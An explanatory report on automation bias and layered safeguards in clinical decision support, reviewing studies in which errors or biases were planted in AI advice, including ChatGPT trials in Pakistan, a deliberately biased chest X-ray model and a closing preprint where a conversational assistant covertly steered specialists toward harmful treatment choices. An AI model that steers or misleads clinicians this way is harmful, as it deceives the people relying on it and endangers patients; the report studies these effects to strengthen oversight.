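# Layered Protection Against AI Errors in Clinical Decision Support

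## How AI advice goes wrong and where it can be caught

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a diagnosis, a risk score, a dose, or a warning that two medicines should not be taken together. Older systems apply rules that doctors and pharmacists wrote. Newer ones use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past records or images. Some of these use a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and answers in ordinary language, such as the models behind ChatGPT. All of these systems are sometimes wrong, so hospitals depend on layers of safeguards, each of which can stop errors that the previous one missed. How well the layers protect patients depends on how many errors each one catches and on whether adding one layer weakens the next.

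### One patient's path

Suppose a hospital admits a 70-year-old woman with pneumonia. A nurse enters her weight, allergies and usual medicines into the electronic record, which already holds a kidney test from last year. Her kidneys have weakened since then. An AI tool uses the record to recommend an antibiotic at a dose that suits the old test result but is too high for her now.

The first chance to stop the dose is a software check, in which a second program compares the recommendation with dosing rules before any clinician sees it. If this program uses the same old kidney test, it will pass the dose. The display can then help by showing the date of the kidney test beside the dose, which gives the doctor a reason to order a new test. The dose alone gives the doctor little to go on. The doctor's own judgement is another layer, since the doctor can look the drug up, examine the patient, or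 simply find the dose odd. Once the doctor signs the order, a pharmacist reviews it and a nurse gives the drug, and either may object. In radiology, a second reader who examines the same images has a similar role.

Two more layers of protection are further from the bedside and usually act too late to help this woman. Over weeks or months, hospital staff can track how often the tool's advice was wrong and what happened to the patients, then repair the tool or switch it off. Regulators decide what evidence a manufacturer must produce before it sells the tool.

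A person can notice a discrepancy and still let an error through. The PSQH article *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* reports the case of a patient who was due 300 mg of Dilantin, an anti-seizure drug. The nurse saw that the screen of the ward's automated dispensing cabinet did not match the patient's medication record, but assumed the screen was right. The patient received 300 mg of long-acting diltiazem, a heart and blood-pressure drug, instead. Staff discovered the mistake the next morning, when the patient had low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat. The case did not involve AI, but a doctor faces the same choice between conflicting sources when an AI recommendation contradicts the chart.

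### Errors, distortions and how clinicians respond

An error is AI advice that is unintentionally wrong for the patient. For example, software that interprets electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) sometimes reports atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a patient who does not have it.

A distortion pushes advice consistently in one direction. It can come from biased data, the wording of a request or deliberate interference. For example, a hospital might train a risk score on records from years when its doctors seldom tested one group of patients for heart disease. Those records would contain few diagnoses in that group, so the score would underestimate the risk for its members. Each low score may look reasonable by itself, so a doctor who sees one patient at a time is unlikely to notice the error. Hospital monitoring is more likely to catch it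 because it can compare many patients.

Machine-learning tools may also fail without warning. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) points out that a usually reliable system may still predict a low risk of malignancy with full confidence when given an unfamiliar kind of input, and a busy clinician may then stop considering alternatives.

Wrong advice can harm a patient through what a clinician does or fails to do. A commission error is a mistake made by following wrong advice. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease consultation, cites an ECG example in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. An omission error is a failure to do something necessary, often because the software raised no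 warning. For example, a doctor might prescribe a dangerous combination of medicines because no alert appeared.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, produced both omission and commission errors in one experiment. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine fictional patients on a simulated system. Each patient's list contained one medicine that the student should not prescribe, and a pharmacist rated most of these hazards as serious and one as potentially lethal. The system had no alerts in some scenarios, correctly flagged the dangerous medicine in others, and flagged a safe medicine instead in the rest.

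Without alerts, the students missed the dangerous medicine in 49.1% of scenarios. The rate fell to 8.3% with correct alerts and rose to 77.8% with the faulty system. False alerts led students to leave out the safe medicine in 64.3% of scenarios, compared with 7.4% without alerts. This happened even though the researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check them against the system's drug reference.

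Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Under-reliance is the opposite failure, in which a clinician rejects or ignores correct advice. The students showed this too. The 8.3% who overrode a correct alert and prescribed the dangerous medicine often did so on the ground that the patient regularly took the drug or needed it for the condition in question. Lyell and colleagues warn against assuming that any of these effects would be the same size on hospital wards. The participants had little experience of prescribing, no patient was at risk, and the researchers had set how often the alerts were wrong.

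### The early reviews and the 26% figure

Research on automation bias began in aviation and reached medicine later. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed this research with a focus on health care in *Automation bias*. They observed that most studies found better overall performance with decision support but often overlooked the new errors the software introduced. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), details a review of 74 studies from medicine, aviation and other fields.

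A widely cited figure from that work is that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Goddard calculated it by pooling four small medical studies. In three of them, doctors read ECGs with or without an incorrect computer interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for mistakes in computer-generated or handwritten orders for children's drug infusions. Participants decided wrongly in 231 of 427 instances (about 54%) with the faulty computer output and in 172 of 407 (about 42%) without it. The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). The 26% is therefore a relative increase, and the absolute increase was about 12 percentage points.

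Goddard calculated this figure, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) credits it to a later review, *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017). The figure is weak evidence for claims about current AI, because the ECG programs belonged to an earlier generation and a handwritten order is not quite the same as no advice. Wrong advice could still have serious consequences. In one of the ECG studies, 17 of 56 residents who saw the wrong interpretation recommended an urgent procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 5 of 49 who did not see it.

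Goddard preferred another measure, the negative consultation, in which a clinician has the right answer, consults the system and changes to a wrong one. This measure leaves out clinicians who would have been wrong anyway. Across four studies, negative consultations occurred in 6% to 11% of cases. In one of them, clinicians gained a correct diagnosis in 12% of cases and lost one in 6%, so new mistakes cancelled half the benefit. However, these studies did not control for people who change their minds without advice, and more recent data show that this matters a good deal.

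Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in single tasks, although it was usually thought to occur only when people were multitasking. These single tasks were typically diagnostic, where checking the machine's answer takes a lot of work, and Lyell and Coiera suggested reducing the mental load on clinicians. The prescribing experiment of the same year did not support this idea. Neither interruptions nor more complicated patients changed the rate of automation bias, but the students missed so many hazards even in the simple scenarios that the difference in difficulty may have been too small to show an effect.

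### What the 2025 review found

*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research on machine-learning tools. From 5,850 articles, it selected 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals who used an AI tool. Thirteen studies analyzed correct and incorrect AI advice separately, and nine of these reported that incorrect advice lowered diagnostic performance. However, in two studies clinicians agreed with incorrect recommendations less often than with correct ones, and in two studies experts were less likely than non-experts to follow incorrect advice.

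However, experience did not predict who would benefit. Nine studies found that AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts about equally, six found a larger gain for non-experts, and two found a larger gain for experts. Jackson and colleagues plausibly attribute this to experts' tendency to accept AI advice less readily. This helps experts avoid the tool's errors but also leads them to reject correct advice, so the net effect depends on how good they are compared with the tool. Jackson and colleagues also cite hospital deployments in which clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their judgement, and patients' outcomes did not change.

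From this they argue that researchers should stop trying to raise trust in AI and aim for "appropriate trust", meaning that clinicians accept advice when it deserves acceptance. To measure this, researchers need to know how the clinician and the AI each perform alone, how they perform together, and what the clinician did with each recommendation. Few studies collect enough of this information, and only five of the 45 measured attitudes, actions and performance together.

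Most of the 45 studies dealt with simple decisions, and few of the tools could hold a conversation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns that an LLM's fluent, confident prose may make automation bias more likely, but notes that the studies it covers did not test this directly. Two randomized trials in Pakistan came closer by planting errors in ChatGPT's answers to see whether doctors would catch them.

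### Counting reliance in both directions

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually complete counts from a study of AI advice in otoendoscopy, the examination of the ear with a small camera. At a hospital in Seoul, 13 clinicians (three professors of otology, five senior residents and five junior residents) each diagnosed 100 ear images as chronic infection with a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Three months later they diagnosed the same images in a new order, with the AI's answer on the screen. The AI gave no explanation or measure of confidence. On its own, it diagnosed 95 of the 100 images correctly.

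That makes 1,300 pairs of diagnoses. In 499 of them, the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. Reliance is visible only in these cases, because the clinician had to choose between the two diagnoses.

| Clinician's response to the AI | Final diagnosis correct | Final diagnosis wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted its answer | 379 | 16 | 395 |
| Rejected its answer | 33 | 71 | 104 |

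The 16 accepted answers that proved wrong are commission errors. The bottom row is harder to classify, because a clinician who rejected the AI's answer and ended up wrong may have turned down a correct answer or replaced one wrong answer with another. The AI was wrong about five images, and 13 clinicians saw each one, so it gave wrong advice 65 times. The 16 commission errors and the 33 successful rejections account for 49 of those. That leaves at most 16 failed rejections in which the AI was also wrong, so clinicians rejected a correct answer in at least 55 of the 71 failed rejections.

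When the AI contradicted a clinician, the clinician accepted its answer 84% to 87% of the time if the AI was right and 25% to 33% of the time if it was wrong. The clinicians could largely tell good advice from bad, but they still missed more diagnoses by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. Their overall accuracy rose from 64% to 90%, short of the AI's 95%.

Seniority had mixed effects on how well doctors used the AI's advice. When the AI disagreed with them, the professors accepted its answer in 66% of cases, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. The professors were right in 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected its answer, while junior residents were right in 8 of 48. But the professors also gave up correct diagnoses at the highest rate, in 15 of 300 readings, and with the AI's help they performed worse than the senior residents.

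Over the whole study, clinicians corrected 384 initial errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to incorrect ones. Only 13 of those 46 changes followed a disagreement with the AI and so could be attributed to automation bias. In the other 33, the first diagnosis had matched the AI's answer, and the clinician changed it three months later, when reading with the AI's help. Yi and colleagues attribute these 33 changes to ordinary variation between readings. The same variation could account for some of the 384 corrections, as could learning during the three months, because every clinician did the unaided reading first. The images were also easier to classify than those in everyday practice, because the researchers kept only images on which two specialists had agreed and excluded ears with no abnormality.

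Where the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a clinician moves towards the advice. The usual formula is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate).

Weight of advice measures how far people move from their first judgement towards the advice they receive, from zero if they ignore it to one if they adopt it completely. A pathologist who first judges that 40% of the cells in a sample are cancerous, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of advice of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts make such estimates twice, two weeks apart, and analysed them with a statistical model related to this measure. The AI's figure had almost as much influence on the final estimate as the expert's own first figure, and more when time was short. Experts abandoned a correct first judgement after wrong advice in about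 7% of cases, which is within Goddard's range. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting mistakes larger.

### The arithmetic of layers

Counts like these describe only one layer, the clinician, but what reaches a patient depends on all the layers. In a hypothetical example, an AI tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A software check flags 60% of the wrong ones, and staff correct them. The other 40 go to a clinician, who catches half, so 100 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 wrong recommendations reach patients.

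Suppose the clinician trusts the software check and looks less hard at anything that has passed it. The clinician then catches only 20% of the remaining errors, so 100 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 32 reach patients. That is still fewer than the 50 that would reach them with no software check, when the clinician catches half. But a weaker check could do net harm. If it caught only 30% of errors and the clinician trusted it just as much, 100 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 wrong recommendations would reach patients.

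The 900 correct recommendations pass through the same layers. If the software check wrongly flags 10% of them, it raises 90 false alarms on top of its 60 justified ones, so three in five flags are mistaken. At two minutes each, the 150 flags take five hours to review, three of them spent on correct advice. Clinicians also reject correct advice. A careful clinician who rejects 10% of the remaining 810 correct recommendations discards 81 of them in order to catch 20 wrong ones. That may be worthwhile if the wrong ones are fatal overdoses and discarding the correct ones causes only a delay. False alarms also make the software check less effective, because clinicians who see too many unhelpful warnings get into the habit of dismissing them, including justified ones. This is called alert fatigue, and it is a risk for any tool that interrupts clinicians, including AI Consult in Kenyan clinics.

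Multiplying the two layers' ordinary miss rates gives the chance that both miss an error only if the layers fail independently, meaning that the clinician is equally likely to miss an error whether or not the software check missed it. If the layers don't fail independently, the first layer's miss rate has to be multiplied by the second layer's miss rate *on the errors that got past the first*.

Clinicians' vigilance appears to depend on the software they use. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, found that people checked the safety of prescriptions less when they had decision support, and that less checking was associated with more errors when the support was wrong. A better system may make this worse, because people are least likely to catch errors from a system that has generally been reliable. The figures of 50%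 and 20% in the example are invented, but the evidence supports a fall.

Independence can also fail while everyone stays as vigilant as before, because some errors are hard for every layer to catch. Suppose 50 of the 100 wrong recommendations are obvious and 50 are subtle. The software check catches 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones, still 60 in all. The clinician, working alone, would catch 80% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones, again half. But after the software check, 5 obvious errors and 35 subtle ones are left, and the clinician catches only 4 and 7 of them. The other 29 reach patients, although multiplying the overall miss rates of 40% and 50% predicts only 20. The woman with pneumonia is an extreme case. If the AI tool, the software check and the doctor all rely on last year's kidney test, they will all miss her overdose, however well each does with other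 patients.

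## Doctors shown wrong ChatGPT answers: two randomized trials in Pakistan

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a professor of computer science at Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), ran two randomized trials with LUMS colleagues and doctors from Lahore hospitals. In both, doctors diagnosed vignettes (written patient cases) and could consult advice from ChatGPT. The first trial tested how far the doctors' scores would fall when the researchers planted errors in some of the advice. The second tested whether a warning signal beside the advice would raise scores.

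### Errors planted in half the cases

The first trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran from 20 June to 15 August 2025, and *NEJM AI* later published it. The 44 participants came from several medical institutions in Pakistan and joined in person or by video. All had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course that covered what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes for six vignettes. For each vignette, they could choose to open a recommendation from GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and could also use their ordinary reference sources.

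The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to receive GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations and the other 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. In the registry entry, which MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* reproduces, the researchers describe these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and say that trained doctors should be able to identify them.

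Three doctors graded the responses without knowing which group each came from. Participants given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint. For the diagnosis each participant considered most likely, the average scores were 90.5% with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Few participants can have received the half marks available for a reasonable second-best diagnosis, because the spread of the scores is close to what all-or-nothing marking would produce. The leading diagnosis was therefore wrong in roughly one case in four with flawed advice, compared with one in ten with error-free advice.

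The main score depends heavily on that leading diagnosis. Doctors earned 18 points for the best leading diagnosis, one point for each of three plausible diagnoses, further points for findings that supported or opposed each one, and up to three points for sensible next steps. If each diagnosis carried one point for supporting findings and one for opposing findings, the leading diagnosis made up 18 of 30 points, and it accounts for about three quarters of the gap between the groups. An earlier registration, the AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave the leading diagnosis only two points, out of 23 on the same assumption. The trial therefore mostly tests whether doctors adopted a wrong answer and gives much less weight to how well they reasoned.

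An average over six cases also understates the effect of a planted error, because three of the cases contained none. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the whole 14-point difference came from the other three, or about 28 points per flawed case. NEJM Clinician, which summarizes new research for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors had no effect on the 30% who didn't, the loss among those who did would be nearer 40 points per flawed case. Both figures depend on assumptions that may be somewhat off, but they are closer than the 14-point difference to what matters in practice, the effect of a wrong answer on a doctor who reads it.

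The researchers had planned for 25 doctors in each group, enough to detect a difference of 8 points, and they found a difference well above that. But the 44 doctors gave at most 264 case answers, and one doctor's six answers tend to resemble each other, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

### No group worked without AI

Both groups had AI advice, so the 14-point gap reflects the difference between good advice and partly bad advice. It does not show whether the doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone, and the published scores are consistent with either possibility. If the same doctors would have scored 80% unaided, sound advice added about 5 points and the flawed set took away about 7. If they would have scored only 60%, even the flawed set raised their scores by 13 points, because the three correct recommendations helped more than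 the three wrong ones hurt.

Another trial by the same team, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, did include doctors without AI. In that trial, 58 doctors with similar training completed up to six vignettes each. Those with GPT-4o scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with conventional resources only. Scores from the two trials are clearly not on the same scale, since doctors with unaltered GPT-4o advice scored 71.4% in this trial and 84.9% in the other. The 42.6% therefore can't serve as the missing baseline, even though doctors given flawed advice scored about 31 points higher.

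Only studies that also test clinicians without assistance can show whether wrong advice is worse than no advice. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, students missed far more hazards with a faulty system than with none. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that, in cases where the AI was wrong, clinicians were right 63% of the time on their own and 53% of the time with the AI. The planted errors in Pakistan probably also made doctors less accurate than they would have been unaided on the three cases that contained them, although the trial did not measure this.

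### Would any wrong information do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise a different objection, that any wrong information degrades diagnostic reasoning. A doctor may also make a wrong diagnosis after reading a misleading referral letter or hearing a senior colleague's mistaken opinion, and nobody would call that automation bias. On this view, the trial showed that false statements mislead people, which was already known, and it mattered little that the statements came from a computer.

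The design does not rule this out. Automation bias concerns the source of advice, but both groups got their advice from the same source, and the researchers varied only whether it was correct. To isolate the machine's effect, they would have needed a third group that read the same flawed text under a colleague's name. The objection would hold if that group lost as many points, while a smaller loss would mean that something about the machine made doctors less careful. The trial also did not require doctors to commit to a diagnosis before they could open the advice, so there is no way to count how many abandoned a correct answer, which is the measure Goddard preferred.

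Two features of the trial support the researchers' interpretation, though neither settles the matter. The doctors chose whether to open the advice, whereas they would have had no such choice about false information in a referral letter. They had also just spent hours learning that such advice can be wrong, and they had reference sources at hand to check it. A doctor who then accepts a detectable error has relied on the advice more than the training recommended. But people also fail to check what colleagues tell them, and similar training about colleagues' mistakes might have worked no better.

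Which safeguard is worth building depends on why doctors accept wrong answers. If they defer to machines in particular, lowering their trust in machines should help. If they are poor at noticing false statements in a plausible account, general warnings about AI will do little, and they need something that flags the specific wrong answer.

### What AI-literacy training adds

Training is an appealing layer because it needs no change to the software and applies to every tool a doctor might use. In the first trial, 20 hours of training did not prevent a substantial loss of 14 points. The trial does not show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained group for comparison.

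The doctors also couldn't use the prompt-writing skills they had learned in the course, because the trial gave them fixed text in which the researchers had already planted errors. In ordinary use, a doctor can rephrase the question or ask the model for evidence against its own diagnosis. This may reveal such a mistake, but it may equally produce a more persuasive defence of the wrong answer.

Supporters of training can point to a contrast between two other trials. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 with US doctors who had not taken such a course. Their median score was 76.3% with ChatGPT and 73.7% without it, while ChatGPT alone scored more than 92%, according to *Does AI Improve Doctors' Diagnoses?*, an account from UVA Health, one of the participating hospitals. The researchers concluded that doctors need formal training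 to benefit. The trained doctors in Pakistan later scored 27.5 points higher with GPT-4o, after adjustment. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a later simulation study, cites recent work suggesting that LLM support may help more when combined with AI-literacy training.

The contrast is weaker than it looks. Doctors with AI scored similarly in the two countries, at 76.3% and, in Pakistan, 71.4%. Without AI, the scores were 73.7% and 42.6%, so the doctors in Pakistan had much more room to improve. The trials also used different models and grading, and the scores are medians in one trial and means in the other. Neither trial gave the course to only some of its doctors, so neither can show the effect of training.

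Training also has to limit under-reliance. In the Pakistani trial with an unaided group, GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained doctors who could consult it, so the doctors evidently did not use some of its correct answers. But according to LUMS, doctors outperformed the model in 31% of cases, which Qazi says involved red flags and contextual factors that the AI seems to have missed. Doctors are supposed to add this kind of judgement, and the difficulty is knowing which cases call for it.

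### A traffic light beside the advice

The second trial tested whether a warning signal could help doctors with this problem. In the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 doctors with AI training to diagnose six vignettes with or without the signal. This time both groups could see the same six ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. As before, the doctors chose whether to open the recommendations.

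The signal had two parts, which appeared when a doctor opened the advice panel. The first, at the top, was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, which was the same for every case. It was meant to remind doctors that the model makes mistakes. The researchers call it an anchoring cue because people tend to judge later information against the first number they see. The second part, below it and beside the recommendation, was a number and a coloured light specific to the case.

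The researchers produced the light by having three LLMs from different developers (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1) rate their confidence in the recommendation. They then compared the mean rating with ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, following rules in the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva. This table uses invented ratings and an assumed benchmark accuracy of 90%.

| Colour | Rule | Example ratings | Mean |
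|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Mean below the benchmark accuracy | 95, 85, 70 | 83.3 |
| Orange | Mean at or above the benchmark accuracy but below 100% | 100, 100, 76 | 92 |
| Green | Mean of 100% | 100, 100, 100 | 100 |

Doctors who saw the signal scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The interval excludes zero, but it ranges from a gain too small to matter much to one that would offset most of the 14-point loss in the first trial. The second trial used a newer model and had no group with error-free advice, so it cannot show how much wrong advice lowered its doctors' scores or what share of that loss the signal recovered. The researchers had registered a target of 50 participants and enrolled 72, which makes the estimate more precise as long as nobody decided when to stop enrolling after seeing results.

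The 7.6 points could also have come from more than one source. According to the registry record on Syfrah (2026), the scoring again gave 18 points to the best leading diagnosis and covered all six cases. Doctors may have caught more of the planted errors, as intended. They may also have followed correct advice more readily when the light was green or orange. Both are good for patients, but only catching more errors reduces automation bias.

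The trial also could not separate the effects of the two parts of the signal, because one group saw both and the other saw neither. That would take four groups: no signal, the benchmark figure alone, the light alone, and both together. Even then, the light would depend on the benchmark figure, which sets the point at which it turns red. With the ratings in the orange row above, the same advice would get a red light if the model had scored 95% on the benchmark. A fifth group, shown a light of random colour, would show how much of the gain comes simply from having something on the screen that makes doctors slow down.

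There is some reason to think the light produced most of the effect. The benchmark figure was identical for the three sound recommendations and the three flawed ones, so it could not help a doctor tell them apart. Half of the advice in this session was wrong, so a doctor who took a figure of 90% at face value would have trusted the advice too much. The figure might have helped doctors who would otherwise have assumed that ChatGPT was almost never wrong, but the participants had all taken a course that taught them otherwise.

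### When the light is wrong

The light is also AI output, and a doctor can trust it too much. If it turns green or orange beside a wrong recommendation, the doctor has a second reason to accept the mistake. The researchers foresaw this and kept the standard safety warnings on the screen even when the light was green, but doctors may not read a standard warning beside a green light.

Like a weak software check, such a signal can do net harm if it misses too many errors. Suppose doctors catch 50% of wrong recommendations with no signal, 80% when the light is red, and 30% when it is orange or green because they have relaxed. If the light turns red for 70% of wrong recommendations, doctors catch 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65% of them. If it turns red for only 40%, they catch 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%, the same as with no signal. Below 40%, they would do better without it. These percentages are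 invented, and real ones would have to come from a trial that recorded what doctors did under each colour.

The researchers planned to compare the signal's effect across colours. But with six vignettes, each colour can have applied to only a few cases, and the colour depended on the case. If doctors gained more from red lights than from orange ones, the red-light cases might simply have been easier to correct on a second look. A direct test would show the same wrong recommendation to some doctors with a green light and to others with a red one, then do the same with a correct recommendation.

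The trial may also have made the light look more reliable than it would be in a clinic, because planted errors are an easy test of the raters' independence. One of the three raters, GPT-5.1, belongs to the same model generation as the adviser, ChatGPT-5.1. This probably did little harm in the trial, because the researchers had planted the errors and GPT-5.1 was rating text that differed from what it would have produced itself. In a clinic, the errors would be the model's own. A model that has misread a case is likely to approve its own misreading, and models from other developers may make the same mistake if they were trained on similar text.

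Averaging the ratings can also hide an important warning. In the orange row of the table, two models give very high ratings and the third gives a much lower one. If only the third model took into account that the patient takes a blood thinner, its rating is the most valuable of the three, but the doctor sees an orange light and a mean of 92. Showing the lowest rating, or stating that the models disagree, would preserve that information but would also cause more false alarms.

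A much larger share of red lights would be false alarms in practice than in the trial, because fewer recommendations would be wrong. Suppose the light turns red for 70% of wrong recommendations and 20% of correct ones. When half of all recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 78% of red lights are justified. If only 5% are wrong, then out of 1,000 recommendations the light turns red for 35 of the 50 wrong ones and 190 of the 950 correct ones, so only about one red light in six is justified. At that rate alert fatigue is likely, but it would take longer than a 75-minute session to develop. Some designs avoid the problem of disregarded warnings by withholding doubtful advice, whereas a traffic light leaves the wrong answer on the screen and the doctor has to decide how much to trust the colour.

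## Advice that is biased or deliberately steered

The errors researchers planted in the Pakistani trials were separate mistakes, and a doctor could in principle have caught each one from the case itself. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, describes one. The patient had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened through the day, and a blood test that pointed to myasthenia gravis, a disease in which signals from nerves to muscles fail. The AI's answer was amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, and it cited an electrical muscle test that was not in the case.

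Biased or deliberately steered advice may be impossible to detect from a single case. For example, a tool that reports pneumonia whenever a breathless patient is over 80, whatever the X-ray shows, will often be right. When it is wrong, it still names a diagnosis that any doctor would consider.

Clinicians also often miss scattered errors. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) reports an experiment in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o, and 13% of the clinicians detected none. The experiment did not include distorted advice, so it can't show which kind of fault is harder to notice. The claim that distortion is harder to notice is based on the reasoning above and on two experiments in which clinicians received advice biased in one direction.

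### A chest X-ray model with a planted bias

For the earlier experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023, mostly before the release of ChatGPT. Each clinician saw nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop supplying enough oxygen or clearing enough carbon dioxide. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, long-term damage to the airways) was a cause.

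Two vignettes had no AI input and served as the baseline. Six included an AI model's scores for the three diagnoses, and in three of those the researchers had deliberately biased the model. The ninth included the opinion of a hypothetical colleague. The researchers also randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see an explanation with each AI score, a heat map that coloured the parts of the chest X-ray that most influenced the score. The other 231 saw only the scores.

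Unaided, the clinicians made the right judgement 73.0% of the time.

| AI model | Heat map | Change from unaided accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | +2.9 |
| Standard | Yes | +4.4 |
| Biased | No | −11.3 |
| Biased | Yes | −9.1 |

Each patient required three judgements, so a fall of 11.3 points means about one more wrong judgement for every three patients. Comparison with the trial's unaided baseline showed that these clinicians did worse with the biased advice than with no advice, a question the first Pakistani trial had left open.

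The biased model also lowered accuracy by about four times as much as the sound model raised it. On these figures, a tool without heat maps would do net harm once its bias affected more than about one patient in five (2.9 ÷ 14.2 = 20%). This estimate treats all wrong judgements as equally serious, which they are not, but it shows roughly how little bias can cancel the benefit of a modestly useful tool.

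### Why the heat maps did not expose the bias

The heat maps should have revealed the bias. According to Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an account from the researchers' own institution, the maps highlighted features irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Low bone density is a sign of age and does not indicate whether the lungs are infected.

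Yet with the biased model, clinicians who saw the heat maps did only 2.3 points better than those who did not see them, and Jabbour and colleagues could not distinguish this difference from chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). The heat maps may therefore have recovered more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse, but they are very unlikely to have recovered all of it.

To benefit from such a heat map, a clinician has to notice that the coloured area is irrelevant and then conclude that the score is unreliable. Neither step is easy for someone thinking about the patient. A heat map marks a location without giving a reason, so colour at the edge of a lung might reflect fluid, a rib or an image artefact. The clinicians also had little chance to see a pattern, because each used the biased model only three times, in a session that also included three sound sets of scores.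 The experiment is therefore a good test of whether clinicians will reject a biased score when they see one, but a poor test of whether they would discover the bias after using the tool for a year.

Later research on heat maps has been similarly discouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. Written explanations carry a further risk. In a trial by Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, misleading explanations lowered medical students' diagnostic accuracy.

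The same kind of explanation has worked better for people who were examining the model rather than treating a patient. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted which intensive-care patients would die. On inspection, one of the strong predictors turned out to be a visit from a priest. The prediction may have been accurate in that hospital, but it would fail wherever priests visited at other times or for other reasons. The paper also describes investigators who applied heat maps and related methods to models that detected COVID-19 pneumonia in chest images, and found that the models relied on features unrelated to the disease. These investigators had time to examine many images and were already looking for a fault, unlike a clinician with one X-ray and a waiting patient.

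### Specialists with a steered assistant

Jabbour's model produced only a score. An LLM can also argue for its answer and respond to a doctor's objections, so a distortion can run through a whole conversation. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, preprint, 7 October 2026) tested whether specialists would notice such distortions. The 225 physicians came from 42 countries and eight disciplines, and all had expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with conditions such as stroke and severe head injury.

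The physicians used an AI assistant to make a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymized cases. Each physician used the same model in two conditions without knowing that the conditions differed. The assistant steered them towards harmful choices in one condition and towards correct choices in the other, which the researchers call aligned. Experts had agreed on which choices were harmful and which were correct. The experiment covered 2,485 decisions in which the assistant had a harmful or correct choice to steer towards.

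| Result | Aligned advice | Steered advice |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Neither (by subtraction) | 15% | 26% |
| Physicians with at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

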